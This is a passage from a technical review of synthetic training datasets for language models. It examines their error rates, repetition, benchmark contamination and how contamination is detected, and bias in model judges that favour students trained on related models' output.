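| Meaning changed by refinement | Someone asks for a tool that draws a Venn diagram from four stated relations. The refined question keeps only one of them. |
| Broken format | The generator was asked for a mathematical word problem and wrote a short biography of the architect. |
| Repeated phrasing | Thousands of word problems by one generator start with the same label. |

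An inspector can easily miss a fault, as the wrong quiz answer shows. "Gypped" comes from "Gypsy", and many people regard it as a slur against Romani people. The website gave the wrong answer, and the refining model added a false explanation of why the phrase doesn't target any group. Yue and colleagues present the result as a good example because the layout is clearer and the answer now has a rationale.

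A pair can also have faults from both its source and its refinement. One question from a website is which economic curve shifts when "Congress goes to war against Canada". The website's answer is that aggregate demand (total spending in the economy) falls, partly because Canada would buy fewer American exports. In the refined answer, exports fall because of American tariffs on imports, which Yue and colleagues list as an error that refinement introduced. But the original answer was already doubtful, since a war usually increases government spending, which raises aggregate demand.

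### Two very different error rates for WebInstruct

Yue and colleagues had human annotators compare 50 refined pairs with the extracted originals. Refinement improved 39 of them (78 percent) and added invented content to five (10 percent). The researchers concluded that the dataset is generally accurate, with a low error rate.

Five cases in 50 give only a rough estimate of the rate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 percent, so between 330,000 and 2.2 million of the ten million pairs could contain content fabricated during refinement. The count excludes mistakes that were already on the website.

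A later check by two of WebInstruct's developers and a colleague did include those mistakes (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025, *Critique Fine-Tuning*). It used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were correct. The paper reports that more than half of the answers in a 50,000-pair sample were wrong, but also that GPT-4o judged about 44 percent wrong in a 50,000-pair subset derived from that sample. Sampling error at this size is less than half a percentage point, too small to explain the gap between the two figures. The judging method may have differed, since the 44 percent comes from detailed critiques of each answer.

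An error rate of 44 percent across the whole dataset would mean 4.4 million wrong answers. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, as the paper acknowledges, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference from the first check. If only 10 percent of the answers were wrong and GPT-4o caught nine in ten of them, it would also have to reject 39 percent of the correct answers to reach 44 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from errors that the first check didn't count.

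In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced about five million WebInstruct entries to their original web pages and dropped questions without a clearly identifiable human-written answer, including those on sites that hide answers behind a membership. They then used Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro to select about a million questions with short, checkable answers. Further filtering left about 230,000, less than 5 percent of the original entries. They called this set WebInstruct-verified, a name that Wang and colleagues also use for a different set of 50,000 pairs.

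Ma and colleagues removed some of the other 95 percent because they were too easy or covered mathematics below university level, not because they were wrong. To find the easy ones, they had Gemini-2.0-Flash attempt each question eight times and discarded it if all eight answers were correct. They also discarded questions it got wrong all eight times, on the assumption that these were probably ambiguous or damaged. But a model that can solve a hard question one time in ten has a 43 percent chance of failing eight times in a row, so this step must also have removed some sound questions. A question with a wrong reference answer could survive if Gemini made the same mistake in some but not all of its attempts.

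### What small samples and automatic graders miss

A fault that affects 1 percent of WebInstruct would appear in 100,000 pairs, yet a random sample of 50 has a 60 percent chance of containing none of them. Estimating a 10 percent error rate to within one percentage point would require checking about 3,500 pairs.

Repetition is even harder to detect from a small sample. If every WebInstruct question appears in two versions, as its method of refinement suggests, a sample of 50 pairs has about one chance in 8,000 of including both versions of the same question. A reader could find every sampled pair acceptable and not notice that half of the dataset is repetition.

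Model graders can grade far more pairs, but a larger sample doesn't remove a grader's bias. Llama-3.3 70B gave NaturalReasoning high ratings, but it had written the questions itself, and Yuan and colleagues had it rate only the questions, on qualities such as whether they were complete and solvable. In their science subset, Llama's own responses disagreed with more than a third of the reference answers, so a dataset with highly rated questions can still have many doubtful answers.

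Simple rule-based checkers make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. Ma and colleagues give the example of a physics problem with the reference answer "4.9 J", for which a checker rejected "4.9 N·m" even though a joule equals a newton-metre. An audit that relied on such a checker would overstate the error rate, especially outside mathematics, where there are more ways to write a correct answer.

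### Repetition and template collapse

Niklaus and colleagues checked 1,000 word problems written by two small generators, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen 3's had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But SmolLM2's data trained better student models. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to template collapse, in which a generator's output is so uniform that the student learns less from it.

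They then checked 10,000 word problems from each of six generator families. The table ranks the families from best to worst by how well their data trained students, averaged over four formats. An "opening" is the first ten characters of an output.

| Generator family | Different openings | Outputs with the most common opening | Outputs without any digits | Correct equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
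| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 23.0% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 2.1% | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 1.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 7.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 7,619 | 0.1% | 78.9% |

The explanation fits the first and last rows well, but not the middle ones. Falcon 3 had the second-fewest openings and produced the second-best training data. Gemma 3 had nearly as many openings as SmolLM2 and came fifth.

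Ten characters is also very little text to compare. Qwen 3's shared opening is just the label "Problem:", so the 7,619 outputs that begin with it could all contain different problems. SmolLM2 looks much more repetitive by this measure than in the smaller check, where its most common starting pattern appeared only three times in the sample. The two checks evidently compared different amounts of text.

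Some of the variety in SmolLM2's outputs comes from failed generations. The outputs ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens, and a four-token output can hardly contain a word problem with a worked solution. The digit test probably misses some failures too, because the architect's biography contains dates and the number of buildings but no calculation.

Niklaus and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. They report a correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and student performance, which would account for about 8 percent of the variation. SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks may also have contributed to its success. An easy way to test whether the repeated label is the problem would be to delete it from Qwen 3's outputs, or vary its wording, then train the student again and see whether the scores change.

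Patel and colleagues measured variety by counting how many FineInstructions pairs each template produced. No template accounts for more than 0.09 percent of the 1.08 billion pairs, and most produced fewer than 1,000. But 0.09 percent is about 970,000 pairs, nearly 4,000 times the average for a template.

The sources of the templates are much less varied. Half of the pairs use GooAQ's search questions, 27 percent use templates from Reddit, and 9 and 6 percent use templates from two collections of chatbot conversations. Each of the other 16 sources supplies at most 1 percent. The effective number of sources, 1/Σp² where p is each source's share of the pairs, is about 3, compared with 20 if all the shares were equal.

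The number of templates and the number of openings measure different things. "What effects does diabetes have?" and "What are the effects of diabetes?" might come from two templates, although they ask for the same information. FinePhrase would look extremely repetitive if judged by its templates, because four prompts produced all 1.35 billion of its examples, but most of the variety in those examples comes from the web pages.

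The number of different questions in WebInstruct is unclear. Its developers report ten million pairs, Ma and colleagues report about five million instructions, and Yuan and colleagues count 13 million unique questions. These figures may come from different versions of the dataset, and a count of unique texts counts a reworded question as a new one.

### Whether correct pairs train better models

SmolLM2's success suggests that a pair's correctness poorly predicts its training value. Only 57.3 percent of its equations were right, compared with 78.9 percent of Qwen 3's. If errors were independent, 11 percent of SmolLM2's four-equation solutions would have no arithmetic errors, compared with 39 percent of Qwen 3's. Yet student models trained on data from the six families scored within about half a point of one another, even on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

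Wang and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they fine-tuned existing models. Each training set had 50,000 examples, and the scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original WebInstruct answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
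| GPT-4o's answers to the original questions | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on the unchecked answers made all three models worse, and Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly half of its score. Training on answers that GPT-4o had approved improved the models slightly. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because answers to easy questions are more likely to be correct and pass the check. Training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions as the unchecked set avoids this problem, and it raised all three scores well above those for the unchecked answers. But GPT-4o's answers probably also differ in style and completeness, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness either.

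These losses contrast with the large gains that Yue and colleagues reported from WebInstruct in 2024, but the base models were very different. Mistral-7B started with a MATH score of at most 16 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B with 49.8 percent. Wang and colleagues point out that newer base models have already had extensive training on reasoning text. A weak model can still learn from a dataset in which nearly half of the answers are wrong, because it has more to gain from seeing how solutions are set out. Copying wrong answers can make a strong model worse, since it may already solve many of the problems correctly. The 2024 models also trained on 200 times as many pairs.

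This may also explain why arithmetic errors mattered so little in the FinePhrase experiments. Those experiments used small student models trained from scratch, and most of the tests didn't require calculation. The NaturalReasoning filter may have had a tiny effect for another reason, since it also discarded correct responses when the reference answer was wrong.

A wrong answer can be useful if the training data identifies it as wrong. In the critique experiment, the student model read a question and its original WebInstruct answer, then learned to produce GPT-4o's assessment of that answer. GPT-4o marked about 44 percent of these answers as wrong, but this training gave the best results for all three models. Wang and colleagues also tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two other mathematics datasets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath. WebInstruct gave the lowest average of the three datasets when the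 model imitated the answers, at 35.1 percent, but the highest when it learned from critiques, at 57.1 percent, compared with about 53 percent for each of the others.

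## Benchmark contamination

A student model trained on the test questions can score well on them without being good at the subject. Most of the gains in the training experiments are higher scores on public tests. Copies of those tests appear across the web, so training data made from web pages may contain test questions.

### How test questions get in

The simplest way for a benchmark question to enter synthetic data is through a web page that contains it. WebInstruct is especially exposed because it seeks out pages that resemble quizzes. Ready-made datasets can also contain test questions, and Held warns that a portion labelled "train" may include the test set of an existing benchmark.

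Benchmark questions can also come from the generator itself, which can reproduce questions it saw in its own training. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a synthetic corpus for science and mathematics, found GSM8K and MMLU questions repeated word for word in its generator's output. Only 17 of 159.6 million documents were contaminated.

The seed queries and example prompts can also resemble test questions, because developers often build them from existing question sets. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that MATHInstruct, a set of 262,000 mathematics instruction-response pairs, contains reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Even MATH's official training problems include 79 near copies of test problems. For example, one test problem is to find how many three-digit positive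 integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to find how many are divisible by 11.

Contamination can also leave no trace in the training text, so that no search of the data can find it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model on a benchmark, then trained students on the teacher's output for unrelated tasks, including meaningless number sequences. The students still picked up some of the benchmark knowledge.

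### What word matching catches

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To look for contamination, a program lists every n-gram in the test questions and searches the training text for each one. The filter in *MiST* (2026), a project on cybersecurity models, first lowercases the text and strips punctuation so that trivial differences don't hide a match.

One GSM8K question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks how much Janet earns each day by selling the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with. The question has 52 words, so it contains 52 − 10 + 1 = 43 sequences of ten consecutive words. A page that copies the question contains all 43, and one match is enough to flag the page.

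Yang and colleagues also give a reworded version, which begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." It keeps every number and the same answer, $18. But the two versions share no run longer than four words ("muffins for her friends", for example), so a ten-word search finds no match. Even replacing every tenth word, five in all, would defeat the search, because it breaks all 43 ten-word runs.

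Matching can also flag text that isn't contaminated. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions about different theorems that both end with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters as words, the two questions share twelve words in a row.

### What developers remove

Yue and colleagues dropped every web page that shared ten consecutive words with a question or answer from their tests. They describe this filter before the refinement step, in which two models reword the question-answer pairs, and they mention no second check. If a website had reworded a test question enough to avoid a ten-word match, the page would pass the filter, and refinement could produce two more versions of the question.

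Patel and colleagues put both the seed queries and the finished pairs into a searchable index and removed n-gram matches to test sets, using scripts from Tulu 3, an earlier open project. *Optimsyn* (2026) explains that the Tulu 3 toolkit splits each test question into runs of five tokens and calculates what fraction of the question's tokens the matching runs cover. Developers then remove examples above a chosen threshold, so a single stock phrase isn't necessarily enough to exclude a document. The toolkit can also compare embeddings, but Patel and colleagues mention only n-grams.

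The Marin project uses a stricter rule. Held reported in September 2026 that the project deletes any document with an exact 13-word match with benchmark text. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.06 percent of the deduplicated text. Because the rule deletes whole documents, the test questions themselves were probably a small part of the deleted text.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, removed 88,625 documents but acknowledges that its search can't find paraphrased or translated benchmark questions. Translation is a particular problem for multilingual data, so *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) cleans its English source documents before translating them into other languages.

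Even these small shares of the training data can cover much of a test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports removing only 0.09 percent of post-training examples, but these matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0 percent of all the questions in 30 benchmarks. If a student would otherwise get half of those questions right and contamination lets it get them all right, its overall score rises by 3 points, which is more than the gap between many rival datasets.

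### The FinePhrase audit

Niklaus and colleagues sampled 5 billion tokens from each of their datasets and flagged every document that shared a 10-gram with any of their test questions.

| Text | Flagged documents per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| **Source pages (FineWeb-HQ)** | 841 |
| **Rewritten pages, average** | 735 |
| Word problems | 744 |
| FAQs | 738 |
| Tables | 731 |
| Tutorials | 728 |
| **Rewritten pages, by generator** | |
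| Falcon 3 | 633 |
| SmolLM2 | 651 |
| Granite 3.1 | 694 |
| Qwen 3 | 746 |
| Gemma 3 | 801 |
| Llama 3.2 | 858 |
| **Other datasets** | |
| Nemotron-CC's synthetic text | 312 |
| SYNTH | 354 |
| DCLM | 365 |
| Cosmopedia | 392 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 785 |
| FineWeb, poor pages | 814 |
| REWIRE | about 1,900 |

The worst result was for tutorials written by Llama 3.2, where the search flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057 percent). Niklaus and colleagues conclude that leaked questions don't explain their gains.

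The paper's other results also suggest that exact copies of test text don't explain why some students scored higher. SmolLM2 and Falcon 3 had the lowest contamination rates of any generators and produced the best students. DCLM had less than half as many flagged documents as FineWeb-HQ, yet its student scored higher. REWIRE's high rate is harder to interpret, because its 70-billion-parameter generator may have remembered more test text than a small one would, but it also rewrote different pages.

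The fall from 841 to 735 is weak evidence that rewriting removes contamination, because a generator is supposed to change a page's wording but keep its information. If a page contains a test question, the FAQ version may ask the same thing without repeating any ten words in a row. The count then falls, but the student model still sees the question and its answer. FinePhrase turns each page into four formats, so one leaked question could become four reworded copies. However, a generator that condenses a page into a table may leave the question out.

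The audit can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by tracing the flagged pages through the rewriting process and having a judge compare each result with the original test question. The lower count is reassuring only if reworded questions don't help a student model, which researchers have tested by planting such questions in training data.

### Planting reworded questions

In the best-known early experiment, in 2023, Yang and colleagues had a strong model reword whole test sets and rejected any version that the usual detectors could still catch. They then tuned existing models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

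| Test | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Even training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options raised the larger model's score to 80.9 percent. But the contamination was extreme, because the student models trained on every question in the test, and did so 16 times in the MMLU experiment.

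Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested smaller amounts of contamination. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if it poses the same task as a test question in different words, poses a more general version of the task, or supplies the key to solving it. They made four reworded versions of each of 125 questions, half of the reasoning puzzles in MuSR, and swapped these 500 duplicates in for 500 of 10,000 ordinary tuning examples. The table shows how much better the resulting students did than students tuned on clean data, after ten passes through the training data.

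| Student | Questions with duplicates | Other MuSR questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 points | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 points | +11.4 points |

The gains on the other questions mean that the students had become better at MuSR puzzles in general and hadn't just memorised answers. In a related experiment with Olmo 3, training on MuSR duplicates left its score on a different set of detective puzzles unchanged. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. However, the detective puzzles are a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them throughout.

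The dose is also less realistic for MuSR than it sounds. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated it from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. They found that 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of training examples for each exercise were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment measures how MBPP's level of contamination would affect MuSR results. Part of Olmo 3's gain also came from the clean model getting worse.

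Results on other tests were mixed. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewording them lowered scores by more than 8 points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7.2 points on unseen MBPP exercises and by 11.7 on HumanEval, a separate programming test. These gains look more like improved programming ability than familiarity with a particular test.

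Small models trained from scratch behave differently. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing up to 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test. Ten copies or fewer made little difference, while about 100 raised scores almost to the maximum. But accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

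The two sets of results are compatible. A tiny model may memorise a solution without learning how to solve the problem, while a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters has already learned enough to recognise a reworded problem. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain the gains of FinePhrase's small students, which were trained from scratch, probably on few copies of any one question. They are a more serious worry for the larger pretrained models that researchers tune on sets like WebInstruct.

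*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked for contamination by deleting every DCLM document with a 13-word match to benchmark text, 0.13 percent of the total, and pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the rest. The filter it was testing still beat random selection. This rules out exact copies as the cause of the filter's advantage, but the deletion would have missed reworded questions.

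### Searching by meaning

Embeddings can find a reworded question because texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. Yang and colleagues tested this on three MMLU subjects, with 100 matching pairs and 100 random ones. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches that the method flags.

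| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word matching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embeddings, then a model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

Embeddings work well in some subjects and badly in others because no single similarity cutoff suits them all. A cutoff of 0.8 separates real matches in algebra, where different questions already look alike, but misses reworded questions in sociology. Lowering it to 0.4 produces many false positives in algebra. The last method in the table avoids this problem by using embeddings only to shortlist pairs, then having a strong model read each one.

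The shortlist also limits the judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of real duplicates and 1 percent of other pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is a real duplicate, a million pairs produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms. On a shortlist where 40 percent of pairs are real duplicates, 98 percent of the judge's flags are correct.

Using this two-step method, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, which an OpenAI model generated. One of these problems is to sum the numbers from 1 to n. The model may have reproduced it from HumanEval, but it is also a common beginner's exercise, so the model could have written it without having seen the test.

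Spiesberger and colleagues searched far more text, covering all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. They found duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 76 percent of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP ones.

The first judge used by Spiesberger and colleagues wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, a test question with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99.7 percent chance of at least one false match, so the judge alone couldn't have supported the headline figures. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. It probably removed most of the mistakes, since about a quarter of the CodeForces problems ended up with no duplicate. Both judges could still have missed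 real duplicates, and the researchers consider their figures lower bounds.

Deciding what should count as contamination is harder. One of their MBPP duplicates is ordinary code for flattening a nested list. Yang and colleagues count a training question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich because MMLU asks the same thing. By that standard, a student model that learns a common fact from a question-answer pair has seen the test if the test asks about that fact, even if nobody copied the question. Instruction data made from web text will contain many such pairs, because it is meant to teach common facts and skills.

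### Fresh questions

New test questions avoid some of these disputes, because a student model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, on which some models scored up to eight points lower than on the original.

Rewording an old test takes less work than writing a new one but can miss contamination in synthetic data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Comparing scores on the original and reworded questions exposed most of the models tuned on the originals, because they did much better on those. It missed all eight models tuned on the reworded questions, which showed no such advantage. Newly written questions exposed these eight, which scored 33.4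 points higher on the reworded questions than on the new ones.

Xiao and Cheng also compared 47 public models and found that contamination hardly changed their order. The models' rankings on the new and original questions had a correlation of 0.972. They estimate that contamination would have to favour some models by about 16 points before it seriously reordered such a leaderboard.

Contamination is a bigger problem for comparing datasets than for ranking models on a leaderboard. The models on a leaderboard may all have seen much the same web pages, so their scores rise together. In a controlled experiment, two student models are trained on different datasets, and reworded test questions may appear in only one of them. The few points this adds to one model's score can decide which dataset looks better.

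Fresh questions of the same type also can't detect shallow generalization. The MuSR students did better on puzzles they had never seen, so they would probably do better on newly written MuSR puzzles too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different test of the same skill on which the model already scores well above chance. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam, in which developers submit their finished models before anyone outside the organising group sees the tasks.

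### Familiar formats

Training data can raise test scores without containing any test questions, just by resembling the test. A model trained on a million multiple-choice questions about gardening, history and law gets a lot of practice at choosing between options, which will help it on a multiple-choice chemistry exam. Deleting every chemistry question from the training data wouldn't remove this advantage.

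Niklaus and colleagues distinguish this "benchmark-format alignment" from the general quality of pretraining data. Their results suggest that this alignment affects scores more than leaked questions do. When SmolLM2 rewrote pages as tables, each followed by a question and answer, the student trained on them scored 18.72 points higher than the DCLM student on SQuAD v2, which asks questions about passages. But over 80 percent of the matches flagged in the audit came from three other tests, including HellaSwag, where the student trained on tables scored below the DCLM student.

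Training data that resembles a test doesn't always raise benchmark scores much. Patel and colleagues point out that the Instruction Pre-Training and Nemotron-CC datasets are written in the style of academic tests, yet training on them barely improved MixEval scores.

Some of the advantage from a familiar format is also useful in practice. Learning to answer questions makes a student model more useful to chatbot users, while learning to pick the right letter from four options helps much less outside multiple-choice tests.

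*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses train-before-test, a way to separate the two effects. Researchers give every model the same practice on a task before testing it, so that none has an advantage from earlier exposure. The FineInstructions experiments did not include this step. The choice of practice material can affect the result. For example, MMLU's official training questions focus on reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge. The paper therefore proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

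## Experiments on bias passed on by the annotating model

Even without leaked test questions, a dataset can carry the habits of the models that wrote and selected its pairs. A student model may copy the generator's style and its gaps in knowledge. If a related model then grades the student, the familiar style can raise the student's score. Generated text can also spread social stereotypes. In some experiments, students have acquired traits that no reader could find in their training data.

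### The refiner's style and knowledge

Yue and colleagues tested how much the choice of refiner matters by training three Mistral-7B students on WebInstruct pairs. The first student trained on pairs refined by Mixtral, the second on pairs refined by Qwen-72B, and the third on both sets combined. Each student trained for 9,000 steps, with 512 pairs per step.

| Refined by | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, science and mathematics | TheoremQA | ARC |
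|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 62.9% | 29.1% | 56.5% | 26.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen-72B | 65.4% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 23.5% | 80.8% |
| Both | 65.6% | 31.0% | 60.5% | 24.8% | 81.8% |

The merged data came first on only three of the five tests, although the paper says it consistently did best, and its average is just 0.9 points above that of the Qwen data. The two refiners' datasets differ more from each other. Qwen's led by 4.1 points on MMLU, while Mixtral's led by 2.6 points on TheoremQA, whose problems each require a named theorem. Each model may have written better explanations in its strongest subjects. With one training run per dataset, though, a gap of two or three points could be noise.

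The merged set was also at a disadvantage, because the 9,000 steps cover about 4.6 million pairs, which is most of a five-million-pair set but less than half of the merged set's ten million. If the merged set contains two versions of every question, its student saw about 71 percent of the distinct questions, while the other students saw about 92 percent. Mixing refiners therefore seems to help slightly, and a developer who gives half of the pages to each model pays nothing extra. Mixing can't remove faults that both models share, such as plausible derivations of wrong answers.

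*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that tuning open models on a stronger model's output improved their style, persona and adherence to instructions much more than their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from the original, despite clear differences in ability. Alpaca fits this pattern, since it tied with its teacher model in a blind comparison but gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

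Later work has weakened the conclusion about problem solving. In the *Critique Fine-Tuning* experiments, fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but left the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B slightly below its starting score. A student model can evidently gain ability from a teacher's worked solutions, but the gain depends heavily on what the base model has already learned, which agrees with the 2023 paper's emphasis on powerful base models.

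Students still copy their teachers' style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then tuned a separate student on each set of answers. A small BERT classifier correctly identified the teacher from a student's answer 82.4 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

Excerpting answers from web pages is the most direct way to keep a generator's style out of the data. In FineInstructions, a model writes at most a fifth of each answer, so the student has much less of the generator's wording to copy. In FinePhrase, where the generator writes everything, the choice of generator family changed the student's average score by up to two points. But excerpting replaces the generator's style with the web page's, and a model may have written the page. The generator also still chooses which part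 of the page becomes the answer.

### Judges that favor related students

Judge models tend to prefer their own text, a bias called self-preference or egocentric bias. This bias may partly explain why Llama-3.3 70B rated its own NaturalReasoning questions highly.

Li, Sun and colleagues give a rough indication of the size of this bias. GPT-4 Preview ranks one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it is also the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. This is very little evidence, because it is a difference of one place for one model.

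Their main experiment concerns a less obvious bias they call preference leakage, in which a judge favors students that learned from a related model. This can happen even if the judge never grades its own text. The researchers had pairs of students answer the requests in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, then had each student's teacher judge which answers were better.

Let W(i, j) be student i's win rate when student j's teacher is the judge, and let mᵢ be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score is

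½ [ (W(i, i) − mᵢ)/mᵢ + (W(j, j) − mⱼ)/mⱼ ].

Suppose two students are equally good, and each wins 62 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38 percent when the other student's teacher does. Each student's average win rate is then 50 percent, and the score is 24 percent, which is close to the result for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
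|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favor of their own students, so a preference that both judges share cancels out. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are neutral judges of each other's students. Both may favor the same kind of answer, which would also explain why each disagreed with Gemini.

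A high score doesn't show which judge is wrong, either. If Gemini tends to choose short answers and its student learned to write them, some people would agree with its choices. To compare GPT-4's choices with human opinion, Li, Sun and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged, each including an answer from a student related to GPT-4. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it, so at least part of the preference is a mistake by human standards.

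The bias depends on how closely the judge is related to the generator. The last column of this table converts each score into the win rate a student would get from the related judge against an equally good rival, if the bias were symmetrical.

| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score | Win rate against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% |
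| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% | 51% |

The drop in the last row may be partly due to weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro probably made noisier choices, and random choices would pull the score toward zero regardless of the models' preferences.

The results for trained generators matter most for web data, because converting a whole crawl usually requires a small generator that has learned from a large one. These results suggest that when the large model judges a student trained on the small generator's data, it is almost as biased as if it had written the data itself. A Llama judge would therefore not be independent of FineInstructions, even though much smaller models filled most of the templates.

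Leakage increased steadily with the generator's share of the training data, with no threshold below which it vanished, so adding human-written pairs reduces the bias without eliminating it. Smaller students showed more leakage, which makes comparisons between datasets less trustworthy, because researchers mostly use small students for them. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, presumably because a judge's taste matters less when there is one right answer.

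### One model family in several roles

A preference for certain features can affect a result more than once if related models write, filter and evaluate. Suppose a generator ends half of its answers with a friendly summary that doesn't affect their quality. A filter from the same family accepts 80 percent of the pairs with a summary and 40 percent of those without. Two thirds of the accepted pairs then have a summary, and the student learns to add one to two thirds of its answers.

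A judge from the same family now compares the student with an equally good rival that never adds summaries. When the student's answer has a summary, the judge picks it 65 percent of the time; otherwise it picks each answer equally often. Two thirds of the student's answers have summaries, so its win rate is ⅔ × 65 + ⅓ × 50 = 60 percent. Without the filter it would be 57.5 percent, and with a judge that had no preference for summaries it would be 50 percent.

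PiKa is the clearest case of this risk among the fine-tuning experiments, because its generator and all three of its judges came from OpenAI. In the experiments with GPT and Gemini, other judges from the generator's company showed less leakage than the generator did when it was the judge, but they sometimes still showed some. A judge from another company would therefore have been a better test.

FineInstructions is less exposed to this bias because Llama models prepared its data and OpenAI models graded the models trained on it. But the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't rule out that OpenAI's judges also favor Llama's style.

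Using an unrelated judge is an easy precaution, and using several is better, because a dataset that wins under all of them is less likely to be ahead only because of one model's preferences. But it is hard to be sure that judges are unrelated, because most developers don't disclose their training data, which may include output from another company's model.

Removing the style before judging gave mixed results. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage score for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. For those of Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8 to 14.6. On the comparisons with human labels, paraphrasing didn't help at all:

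| Method | Excess errors in favor of related students |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

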